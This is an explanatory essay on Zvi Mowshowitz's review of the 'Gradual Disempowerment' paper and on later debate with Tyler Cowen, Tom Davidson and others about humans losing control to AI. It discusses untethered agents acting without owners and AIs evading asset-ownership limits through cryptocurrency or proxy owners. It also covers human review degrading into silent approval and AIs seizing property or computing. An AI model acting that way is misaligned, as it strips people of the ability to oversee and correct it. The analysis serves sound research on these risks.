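# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

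## The paper under review: losing control without an AI takeover (January 2025)

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He studied mathematics at Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and has worked at the trading firm Jane Street. On the blog's About page, he calls himself a journalist and says he usually publishes five posts a week, one of them a long round-up of AI news. In February 2025 he posted *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of "Gradual Disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud had released the month before.

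"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose influence over society's main systems step by step, as AI replaces them in those systems. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe contain a sudden break, in which an AI outwits the people in charge of it or several AIs turn on them together. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a scenario without such a break. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until people no longer control anything that matters. Incremental improvements in AI are enough to start this process, so it could begin before artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

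A second version by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

### Societal systems and two kinds of control

A societal system is a large structure, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that people shape and that shapes their lives. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to societal systems. They call an economy aligned to the degree that it rewards and produces what people want.

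People keep these systems aligned through explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is influence through deliberate acts such as voting and buying. Implicit control comes from a system's need for people's work and thought, which restrains people in power without anyone having to vote. For example, a factory can't run for long if its workers starve, and a government can't govern if its tax collectors and soldiers stop working.

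Implicit control is easy to miss because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. It also supports explicit control. Officials respect an election result partly because voters could otherwise strike, riot or stop paying taxes.

### The six claims

The argument rests on six core claims, all of which Mowshowitz reproduces in his review. In plain words:

1. Governments, economies and similar systems respond to what people do and broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
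2. It continues for two reasons: people act on the systems deliberately, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did and so make the outcomes worse.
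5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the rest.
6. If the systems go far enough wrong, especially together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The paper's argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose control as they become less useful. Pensioners are an awkward case for this claim because they do no paid work, yet in many countries they keep their incomes and vote in large numbers. A defender can answer that the system still needs workers, and that workers care about pensioners because pensioners are their parents and they expect to be old themselves. No society has yet had a whole population that nobody needed, so pensioners show only that some people can keep their standing without working while others work.

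### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, the trouble starts with paid work. Most households earn their money by working, and what they buy guides what firms produce. Once an AI system can do a job more cheaply than a person, a firm that keeps the person has higher costs than its rivals. Some managers will keep people on anyway, out of loyalty or caution. *Position* predicts in its lay summary that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose their place to those who give in.

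Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 dollars of a country's income, and returns on property make up the other 40. If AI takes over all the work, the 60 dollars goes to whoever owns or runs the machines. A family without property then has nothing to spend, so it loses its choice as a consumer. Producers turn to the customers who still have money, such as other firms, governments and a class of owners. The economist Tyler Cowen and Mowshowitz later disputed whether those owners, at least, would stay in charge.

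Kulveit and his co-authors raise the objection that technological disruption has usually left people better off overall. They answer that this depended on growth still requiring people. The power loom ruined hand weavers, but mill owners needed workers to tend it, and those workers could eventually strike and vote. If an AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into, growth no longer requires people.

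Culture covers what people read, watch, believe and teach their children. AI enters it by making pictures, stories and music and by keeping people company. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that machines will out-compete people in both roles, among others. Until now, every song or creed has needed people to invent and repeat it. Plenty of cruel ideas have spread anyway, but a practice that ruined everyone who took it up would run short of people to spread it. AI systems can write, recommend and converse without going through people who have to live with the results.

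The claim about bad incentives applies most directly here. Operators of video feeds that earn money from time spent watching already profit from whatever keeps viewers awake at night. A system that makes each item to fit each viewer lets them pursue that profit much harder, without an editor whose conscience might stop them. There is no clean historical comparison, because people have made and handed down every culture so far.

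There is a closer precedent for the state. Rulers need money and obedience, and they have mostly had to get both from their own populations. A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep those people productive and, up to a point, content, and taxpayers can ask for a say in return. "Gradual Disempowerment" points to rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or another resource. Their rulers can pay for police and subsidies while asking little of the population, so they have less need to offer it representation. A government that lived on taxes on AI companies' profits would have a similarly weak incentive to represent its citizens.

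The same logic applies to the state's use of force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can deliberately lose a file. Officials who automate weapons, surveillance and paperwork depend on fewer people who could stop them by refusing.

The precedent has limits, because resource income does not determine a country's politics by itself. Norway has drawn large oil revenues for about half a century and is still a democracy, though it had a working democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its workers and taxes them. The rentier comparison is therefore evidence only of a tendency, but that tendency appears even in states where rulers still depend on people for nearly everything except revenue. It may also hold in a world where rulers would depend on people for much less, though that is a long extrapolation.

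### One feedback loop

If people lost control of only one system, they could use another to regain it. Voters, for example, have often used the state to restrain employers. In its lay summary, *Position* discusses the hope that state power and cultural attitudes might protect people's economic position in this way, and explains why that hope is likely to fail.

In the paper's example, a company replaces part of its staff with AI, and its costs fall. Its executives now have more money and a strong interest in rules that allow further replacement, so they spend some of the money on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. Legislators choose not to restrict automation, and voters hear repeatedly that it is inevitable or that a rival country will win if they resist it. More firms then replace more people, including firms whose managers had held back, and there is more money for the next round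 of lobbying. Meanwhile, the displaced workers no longer have wages to fund a campaign or jobs to strike from. They also pay much less tax, which gives officials less reason to listen to them.

Industries have lobbied like this for as long as there have been legislatures. In the past the loop had a limit, because they needed workers and customers and could not impoverish all of them without hurting themselves. That limit weakens when AI does the work and other firms or governments do the buying.

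Culture and the state are also part of the feedback loop. Governments with capable AI would gain unprecedented influence over what their citizens think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues add that cultural change alters how people behave in markets and politics. A public used to AI friends and advisers may see little reason to reserve any role for people.

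### Why obedient AI does not stop it

Much technical safety research aims at user-aligned AI, which does what its user or developer intends. Forum writers call this "single-single alignment", meaning that one AI system is aligned with one person or organisation. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports that research, but the lay summary of *Position* calls such methods "not sufficient".

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the damage comes from many separate choices, each of which makes sense to the person who makes it. For example, two rival shipping companies might each have a perfectly obedient AI. Each director asks whether to keep the human dispatchers, and the AI truthfully answers that the company will lose customers if it keeps them and its rival does not. Both directors let their dispatchers go, though both would have preferred that every company keep theirs. This is a collective action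 problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, and it arises here without any AI lying, misunderstanding or disobeying.

The user is also often an organisation. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry or corporation helps the public only as far as that organisation does, and on this theory organisations help the public largely because they need people. If an organisation drifts away from serving the public, a perfectly obedient AI would help it do so more efficiently.

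One can reply that good enough AI advisers would foresee the problem and negotiate a way out for everyone. In a comment under the forum copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argued that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve these problems in people's favour, but admitted to being uncertain. So the case against relying on user-aligned AI is not conclusive. It shows that obedience alone doesn't remove the collective action problem, but not how good the AIs would be at solving it.

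### Why they call it an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe either kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, so people can survive one. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right. They call it "effectively irreversible". To win back control, people would need votes that count, labour worth withholding or money, all of which they would have lost. The point of no return is the moment after which no plausible human action would restore control, and it could pass while daily life still looked comfortable.

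"Gradual Disempowerment" is more cautious about extinction, saying that disempowerment "could plausibly" end in it or something similar. Its reasoning is that human life takes a lot of land, energy and food, and people who own little and produce nothing that whoever controls these resources wants would depend on goodwill to survive. The paper proposes remedies, including taxes on AI revenue and ways to measure human influence, but it also says that no one has a concrete and plausible plan.

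### A conceptual argument, in two versions

Kulveit and his co-authors argue from how institutions work and from historical analogies, without an experiment or a formal model. Readers can check whether each step of the argument follows, but Kulveit and his co-authors don't estimate how far wages would have to fall before votes lost their influence, or how quickly one loop would reinforce the next. The ICML version is an eleven-page position paper, a recognised genre in which researchers argue for a view instead of reporting results.

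The thesis did not change between January and July. The new title states the conclusion outright, and the lay summary repeats the January summary almost word for word. Two phrases in the abstract changed. In January, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that implicit control keeps systems in line with human "interests"; in July they wrote "preferences", which can differ from interests because people can prefer what harms them. This looks like a minor wording edit, since the lay summary still says "interests". The January abstract also discussed bad incentives conditionally, "to the extent that" systems reward outcomes people do not want. The July abstract has a slightly firmer tone, referring to "existing misalignments" that AI may amplify and so assuming that some already exist.

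*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage of disempowerment, in which people will probably compete with teams of one person and an AI assistant before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams outperform people who work alone, and their output expresses values that people alone would not have expressed, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The study's data concern conversations, however, so extending its findings to whole economies again relies on argument.

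## Mowshowitz's review: what he accepts, adds and doubts (February 2025)

Mowshowitz had been trying to make much the same argument before Kulveit and his co-authors published theirs, by his own account with little success. He called it the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, or they lose. Phase 2 begins if they succeed. AI is then more capable than people in essentially every domain, by a growing margin, and people need a stable arrangement that still leaves them in control. Mowshowitz's review describes gradual disempowerment as what happens in Phase 2 unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

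This is a conditional claim. Mowshowitz gives no probabilities, but suppose someone thinks humanity has a 30 per cent chance of getting through Phase 1, and an 80 per cent chance of losing control gradually if it does. That person puts gradual disempowerment at 24 per cent overall, well below the 70 per cent for failing earlier. Mowshowitz ends on this point: to face gradual disempowerment at all is, for him, the good scenario. (Kulveit later objected, in the comments, to reading the two phases as a sequence.)

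He also warns that "gradual" means only slower than a sudden takeover. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had summarised the paper and suggested that the process might take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks people could lose their last chance to stop it sooner than that. The speed matters because most of the remedies are laws and institutions, which take time to create. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to go from first proposal to entry into force.

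### Fewer premises, and one more

Mowshowitz describes his position as "violent super-agreement". He thinks that the case is stronger than the paper makes it and that it doesn't need all six core claims. He doesn't list the ones he would drop, but his comments suggest a shorter argument in which AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, those who hand decisions to AI outcompete those who don't, and nobody can organise a general refusal. This argument hardly depends on whether institutions serve people well today, or on whether they already reward bad outcomes, because even a well-meaning firm would have to hand over its decisions.

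Mowshowitz's shorter argument requires a stronger assumption, though. Kulveit and his co-authors need only incremental improvements in AI for their process to start, while Mowshowitz assumes AI that outclasses people almost everywhere. Someone who doubts that such AI is coming has less reason to accept his version than theirs.

Mowshowitz expects no general refusal because he thinks AI's users would be harder to restrain than its developers. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, whereas nearly every business, ministry and household can use one. Many people think that countries could never agree to pause the development of advanced AI, and he asks how, if that is so, governments would restrain all the users.

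After reading Tyler Cowen's response to the paper, Mowshowitz also added a seventh premise that he thought the paper had left unstated. It is that AIs will increasingly act without any owner directing them, because autonomy is more efficient and people who insist on directing their AIs will lose to people who don't. For example, one wholesaler might approve every contract herself while a competitor gives an AI a budget and a goal and lets it sign. The competitor gets the best suppliers while she is asleep, so she has to let her AI sign as well or lose the business. A few years later, she may still own the company without having read its contracts.

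Mowshowitz's premise is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily hold. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent a flood of orders to the stock market. Owners who bear losses like that have good reason to keep an off switch and someone to watch the system. Whether they keep the switch in Phase 2 depends on whether the person watching can still tell a mistake from a clever move. Once the AI can do that better than the person, the switch mostly costs money, and the premise looks much stronger.

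He then says the scenario does not require AIs to be misaligned, to disobey or misunderstand their instructions, to turn on people or to collude against them. A developer could therefore test every model for deception and disobedience, find none, and still have no evidence against gradual disempowerment.

### His reservations

The first core claim is that societal systems "broadly" give people what they want. Mowshowitz thinks that word is "doing a ton of work". In his view, governments and markets often serve people terribly, but modern economies produce so much surplus that even a bad job is good enough. This weakens the paper's starting point and also supports an optimistic argument. If surplus protects people from bad institutions and AI makes the economy far richer, institutions could get much worse before anyone went hungry. The pessimist therefore also needs the claims about lost wages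 and lost votes, which give reasons the surplus may stop reaching people.

He also thinks the paper overstates the link between taxation and representation. He cites Mitt Romney's remark in the 2012 US presidential campaign that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax, yet those people could still vote. This is a weak counterexample, because most of them paid payroll taxes or had retired. He is more convincing when he argues more broadly that ordinary people have little effective influence even now, and that what they have rests on what they could do if rulers ignored them.

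People could rebel or refuse to work, and Mowshowitz considers physical rebellion the biggest omission from the paper's account of control. Dictators have often ruled against their people's wishes, but they still had to keep those people alive, productive and willing to fight, and they had to worry about revolt. AI would remove those limits. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolution when they cover the state, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

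### The remedies and his replies

The paper's first remedy is a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates, with the proceeds going to people. Mowshowitz likes the idea and would also get rid of income tax on most or all human work. But he doubts that anyone could define the tax, since it is hard to say what counts as AI revenue if nearly all income comes from AI in one way or another. For example, if a consultant reads out advice that an AI wrote, her firm can book the fee as human earnings. A government could avoid that problem by taxing all profits or all consumption, whether people or AI did the work. Even then, it is unclear why a parliament would keep collecting the money for voters who had lost their leverage, a question Mowshowitz also raises.

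Kulveit and his co-authors also suggest rules that would require human oversight of key decisions, limit AI autonomy in important domains and restrict AI ownership of assets. Mowshowitz expects such rules to be expensive and hard to enforce, and countries that adopted them would be competing with countries that had not. An AI could get around the ownership limits by holding cryptocurrency online or paying a person to act as the nominal owner, and he thinks many people would agree to do it. He also doubts the value of human overseers who can't follow the decision and know they may lose their jobs for arguing with the AI.

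Mowshowitz argues that cultural norms against overly autonomous AI would bind only people, who would have strong incentives to break them. Such norms could hold only if people could see violations and punish violators in ways that hurt.

The remaining proposals, meant to strengthen human influence, include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, institutions that can withstand human obsolescence, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. Mowshowitz finds many of them vague. He expects people to try versions of all of them as long as life stays fairly normal, and he thinks the situation would be even more hopeless without them, but he doesn't think they make progress on the central problem. His seventh premise suggests why delegates don't, since someone whose delegate bargains faster than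 she can follow has already left the decision to an AI.

The two sides disagree less than these replies suggest. Kulveit and his co-authors regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and they say they lack a compelling positive vision of how people would keep their influence. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AIs in line with human values.

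### Human oversight, tested in 2026

Later evidence can test Mowshowitz's doubt about oversight more directly than the rest of his review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. Colleagues normally review such changes before accepting them. The paper uses records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to examine what happened to code review as AI came to write about 90 per cent of the changes.

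The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

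This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted. People were the bottleneck, and the company accepted less checking instead of slowing down. But He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are coarse measures that miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, but the lost human reviews may not have been catching much. The company was also pursuing an output target, and might have behaved differently under a legal duty to review. Such a duty could easily produce more silent approvals, though, because a regulator can count approvals but would struggle to check how carefully people reviewed the code.

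In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) start from that weakness. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and quote staff at AI companies who have stopped reading what their models write. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was no choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output. The researcher thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

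Their remedy bears on Mowshowitz's complaint about the paper's plans for measuring human influence: "if you find an issue then what do you do about it?" Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back every release that depended on it until somebody could. The auditors would need to check only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail and the auditors choose at random, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75^17, which is less than 1 per cent. If only one project in twenty would fail, they need 90 audits for the same confidence.

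Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for advanced AI that makes human understanding a condition of continued development. Mowshowitz's objection applies here too, because a company that adopted such a scheme alone would accept delays that its rivals avoid. A regulator could require the audits of every company in its country, but not of companies abroad.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a later forum post, raises a more basic problem with measurement, which is that figures on AI adoption don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer who has AI write all her code, for example, may be getting more of what she wants. The post suggests sending overseers cases they ought to flag and counting how many they let through. Such a test could have shown whether the silent approvers at the company in He and colleagues' study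 were reading what they approved. A reply to the post adds that the test would miss cases where overseers spot a problem but their institution does nothing, for example because it fears liability.

### The point of no return

Mowshowitz calls the point of no return "drawing dead", a poker term for a player who can't win whatever card comes next. He quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who put extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robots are hard to build, but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. Mowshowitz finds that timeline plausible and adds that the loss of control is probably at least partly a matter of degree.

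Mowshowitz even considers that it may already be too late. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its reasoning model r1 with open weights in January 2025, so anyone could download it and nobody could recall it. With r1 in circulation, he writes, it is "not impossible" that humanity has no way out left that it is "plausibly willing to take". Governments could in principle still seize chips and shut down data centres, so his doubt is about their willingness, which can change.

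That also makes the remark very hard to test. No event would show that the point had passed, and each later failure to act could mean either that people can't act or that they haven't yet chosen to. The remark is a somewhat persuasive argument against releasing powerful models irrevocably, but the claim about r1 in particular is speculation, and Mowshowitz presents it that way.

### Asking an aligned AI for the answer

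His first suggestion is not to build ASI until someone has solved the problem, but in February 2025 he didn't consider that an option. His fallback is to build it in a controlled way and ask it what to do. He thinks it very unwise to have AI solve alignment itself, because that means trusting a system before anyone knows it is trustworthy. Gradual disempowerment is a problem that comes after alignment is solved, so people could in principle ask an AI they had good reason to trust. He writes that this "could work", though he wouldn't want it as the main plan.

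The plan fails if people take irreversible steps before they ask the AI. General release of AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) or ASI could be such a step, because it might remove most of the options the AI would otherwise recommend. Some solutions may also need years of preparation. Mowshowitz concludes people must work on the problem now.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another forum essay, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might leave no time to react, so those risks need work in advance. Gradual disempowerment would unfold more slowly, and once it had begun, people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were losing control, they would all have an enormous incentive to stop it. This is a good argument for spending scarce research time elsewhere, provided people can still act once they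 understand what is happening. The feedback loop between money, politics and culture is a reason to doubt that they could. Researchers who spoke to CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026 said the time to prepare was now.

Kulveit had criticised this sort of delegation within days of releasing the paper, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). Kulveit compares many responses to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under some other shell. An economist might leave it to governments, and a political scientist might leave it to the AI companies. Leaving it to future AI is another way to avoid it. The criticism applies to anyone who uses delegation as a reason to stop thinking. It applies much less to Mowshowitz, who names the conditions under which delegation fails and wants people to work on them first. Some commenters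 under the post thought Kulveit was reading too much into people's reluctance. One of them asked for detailed trajectories, such as what the state might look like in five years, so that readers could check whether the problem really does turn up everywhere they look.

### Succession

Mowshowitz also considers succession, in which people deliberately hand control over the future to AIs. He allows that this "doesn't automatically have to mean doom", but he has yet to see a proposal with much chance of avoiding human extinction, or one he expects to preserve much of value.

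In a comment on the paper's summary, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that human disempowerment could be peaceful. He said few people regret that aristocrats lost power in the industrial revolution, partly because everyone else gained and partly because many aristocrats continued to live well. AIs with their own goals could likewise trade with people to mutual benefit. They might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation would be valuable in itself. In his view, people who could no longer earn wages would live off their property, as pensioners do, and the law would protect them, as it already protects each person from everyone else's combined strength.

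Other commenters asked what would make AIs respect that law, since chimpanzees could never have bound humans by one. They also asked whether people's property would last. To illustrate the property question, suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it, while AIs start with 1 per cent and earn 20 per cent. The AIs' wealth equals people's after about 34 years, and after 70 years people hold less than 1 per cent of the total. People are also about 30 times richer than at the start, which illustrates Barnett's point that the world isn't zero-sum. However, that wealth may buy less of what people need to live if AIs bid up the price of land and energy. People could also earn the same return as the AIs by investing in the same things, as long as the AIs had reason to let them.

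Barnett and Mowshowitz differ partly over values, since Barnett thinks AI interests matter in themselves, but they differ more over whether the law would still protect humans after they lost power. The aristocrats are a weak precedent for such protection. They lost power to other people, who needed the same food, air and climate, and some of them still lost their land or were executed.

By late 2026 the dispute had a new name, "handoverism", and a larger audience. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public.

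Mowshowitz's own view has changed little. Around the turn of the year, in *Dos Capital*, he still complained that economic arguments about AI futures rest on assumptions that are unstated and often false. In *Being Against Handoverism*, posted on 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as doomed. In February 2025 he called this the obvious suggestion but set it aside as unavailable. He has become harsher about the fallback. He now criticises AI companies for hoping that people and wiser AIs will "figure something out", which is close to the plan he once said could work. He also writes that it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan.

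## The dispute with Tyler Cowen over who will own and control the AIs

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to Kulveit and colleagues' paper in February 2025 after several readers asked him about it. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". Mowshowitz replied to the post almost line by line.

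Mowshowitz thinks Cowen misread the paper by assuming that people would own and therefore control every AI, and that any threat would have to come from AIs acting together. Mowshowitz is right about the second assumption, but his criticism of the first is harder to judge, partly because Cowen has since changed his position.

### Were people ever in control?

Cowen first asks when humans were ever in control. He mentions Robin Hanson, another economist, who worries that culture drifts because no reliable competition eliminates bad changes. If nobody controls society now, it's unclear what control AI could take away.

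Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen that no single person or body was ever in charge. But he argues that people's preferences, though weighted very unequally, have shaped most of what happened, because rulers and firms needed people's cooperation. When a system failed people badly enough, it broke down, and they changed or replaced it. He then argues from Cowen's own premise. If events followed from the sum of many forces, and the results were good because there were reasons to satisfy people, then the results will stay good only as long as those reasons last, and every decision to hand a task to an AI weakens them.

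Mowshowitz has the better of this exchange. Farmers have never controlled the climate, and a change in it can still ruin them.

### Cheap copies and wide ownership

Cowen notes that the paper predicts people in general will lose power, not that a few rich people will own all the AI. He finds this odd, since others were already cloning DeepSeek's model for tiny sums, and asks why the future wouldn't be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership to boot".

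Mowshowitz answers that this is exactly the scenario he has in mind, in which everyone has an ASI that obeys only them and every company and government has a more powerful one. Under his seventh premise, owners who keep control of their AIs then lose to owners who let theirs act freely. Spreading AI more widely adds competitors and makes it harder for anyone to stop the process.

Cheap copying also does less to spread the benefits of ownership than Cowen suggests. If anyone can copy a model, competition pushes the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. The profits go to whoever owns what nobody can copy, such as chips, power stations and land. A family with a free copy of an excellent model gets cheap advice from it, but probably not an income.

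The technologist Ramez Naam makes a case close to Cowen's in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread broadly. This is a serious answer to people who prefer a few tightly controlled models, but it has less force against Mowshowitz, whose scenario starts after AI has spread.

In February 2025 Mowshowitz simply asserted that many owners would choose to set their AIs free. Cowen now agrees that some do. In August 2026 he announced on Marginal Revolution that he had written an essay with Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. An agent is "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. Cowen and Pearson write that people "can and do set agents free, on purpose". Other agents become untethered when an owner dies, hides behind a shell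 company or starts a chain of sub-agents too long to follow.

The essay explores whether making such agents hold capital would improve their behaviour, much as capital rules make banks more cautious. Agents can't legally hold assets today, so a court has nothing to seize from them. Cowen and Pearson call the idea an exploratory test and don't recommend it.

Cowen's argument therefore no longer depends on every AI having an owner. He and Pearson expect competition to limit unowned AIs, because rival agents would drive down the price of their own work and bid up the price of the computing they run on. But the enforcement they describe works only if agents have to buy computing, hardware and energy from people, through channels subject to the law. If the owners of data centres have also handed their decisions to AIs, as Mowshowitz expects, people may not control that enforcement either.

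### Does rivalry protect the weak?

Cowen argues that any one person has almost no bargaining power against a society that combines against him, with or without AI. But he says societies rarely do this, except to extreme criminals, because people don't collude enough. Rich people don't collude much with one another, and Cowen thinks AIs in China and AIs in America are unlikely to either. He concludes that "checks and balances forever" is the more likely equilibrium.

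Mowshowitz replies that Cowen's point has nothing to do with the paper, which assumes no collusion among AIs and never uses the word. He thinks people are the ones who would have to collude, against the AIs, to keep any influence in the long run. He is right about the paper, but his reply doesn't fully answer Cowen, who has pointed out that a person can be both powerless and safe as long as the powerful keep one another in check. If that is true of each person today, it might later be true of humanity as a whole.

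Mowshowitz gets closer with an analogy. Checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive. Monkeys survive because many people want them to.

The American bison is a harsher example, because rival hunters and hide dealers helped reduce herds of millions to fewer than a thousand animals in the 1870s and 1880s. They did this without forming a cartel, which would have had a reason to leave enough bison to breed. Rivals protect their own property from one another, but they protect a third party only if at least one of them gains by doing so.

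David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave a similar example in an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2025. He imagined a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government might decide to protect the forest. Without one, the city grows plot by plot, and whoever lives at the edge has a strong incentive to take the next piece. In this example, the absence of collusion, which reassures Cowen, dooms the forest. Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which he also finds scary.

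A defender of Cowen can answer that monkeys and bison never owned anything, whereas people already live under a system of property law. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, develops this answer in the podcast interview AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He uses the example of Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, and Alaskans couldn't win a war to stop them. One reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next, and people who fear confiscation work and invest less.

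Assadi expects AIs to reason the same way if they own property and differ in ability. The weaker ones would know that newer models will make them obsolete, so they would oppose any rule that let the strong seize the property of the useless. If the strongest AIs took people's property anyway, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that every AI would expect to be in that group one day. Filan also notes that an AI could use captured computers to run more copies of itself, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people.

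Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, adds a reason to distrust extrapolation from today. The most powerful person in the world now has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence could create one. The balance of power among rivals may not survive such a gap, let alone protect bystanders.

Mowshowitz only partly answers the argument from rivalry, because he shows that rivalry isn't enough by itself but not that it would fail when combined with property law. Still, Cowen's lone individual is protected by more than rivalry. He can work for someone else if one employer mistreats him, and other voters are similar enough to him to fear being treated the same way. The first protection disappears once AI does the work. The second would require AIs to see people's property as the same kind of thing as their own, and Assadi at least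 gives a reason why they might. Cowen's equilibrium is therefore possible, but nothing in his post supports the claim that it would last "forever".

### How much Cowen expects AI to change

Cowen's forecasts help explain why he worries less. In New York in May 2026, he said AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. He estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the US economy, including government, healthcare and higher education, would be very slow to adjust, so he expects AI to lift annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, far below the 20 or 40 per cent that some in Silicon Valley predict.

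If Cowen is right that adjustment will be slow, people keep working, and the economy and the state still depend on them. People therefore keep their implicit control, and gradual disempowerment barely begins. This is a better defence than anything in his 2025 post, but adjustment could stay slow for twenty years and Mowshowitz could still be right about what comes afterwards.

Cowen also accepts part of Mowshowitz's argument about competitive pressure. The Free Press introduced Cowen's March 2026 column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", by saying that governments may be tempted to slow AI development but "our enemies won't". Mowshowitz makes the same argument about every firm and household that might want to hold back.

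Financial markets are unlikely to settle the dispute. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that they have mostly given bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Gradual disempowerment would probably look bullish too, since owners of AI would get richer long before they lost control of it.

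### Davidson's objection: the owners stay in charge

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to stage coups, also starts from ownership but reaches a much darker conclusion than Cowen. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages disappear but argues that people would still own the machines by default. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans.

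Davidson doubts that AIs would get rich even if they did earn wages. Anyone can add AI workers by making more computers, so competition should push an AI's pay down towards the cost of running it and leave it nothing to save. One commenter objected that the same logic would prove that companies can never grow. Davidson adds that, as a last resort, governments could tax away more than half of AI income and give it to people. To make this last, he suggests that the state give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest.

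Cowen also sees no reason why competition would force owners to give AIs capital of their own. An owner can let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the profits. This is a good reply to Mowshowitz, who tends to treat giving up decisions and giving up profits as one step.

Davidson also cannot see how the people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would lose power if their AIs were aligned. He counts only dozens of these leaders. They deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and truthful AIs would warn them of what was coming. At worst, they could stay in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, then take control of whatever the AIs had won. He also thinks people could respond to a slow problem as it emerged.

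He concludes that a small number of owners, executives and officials would end up with power. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

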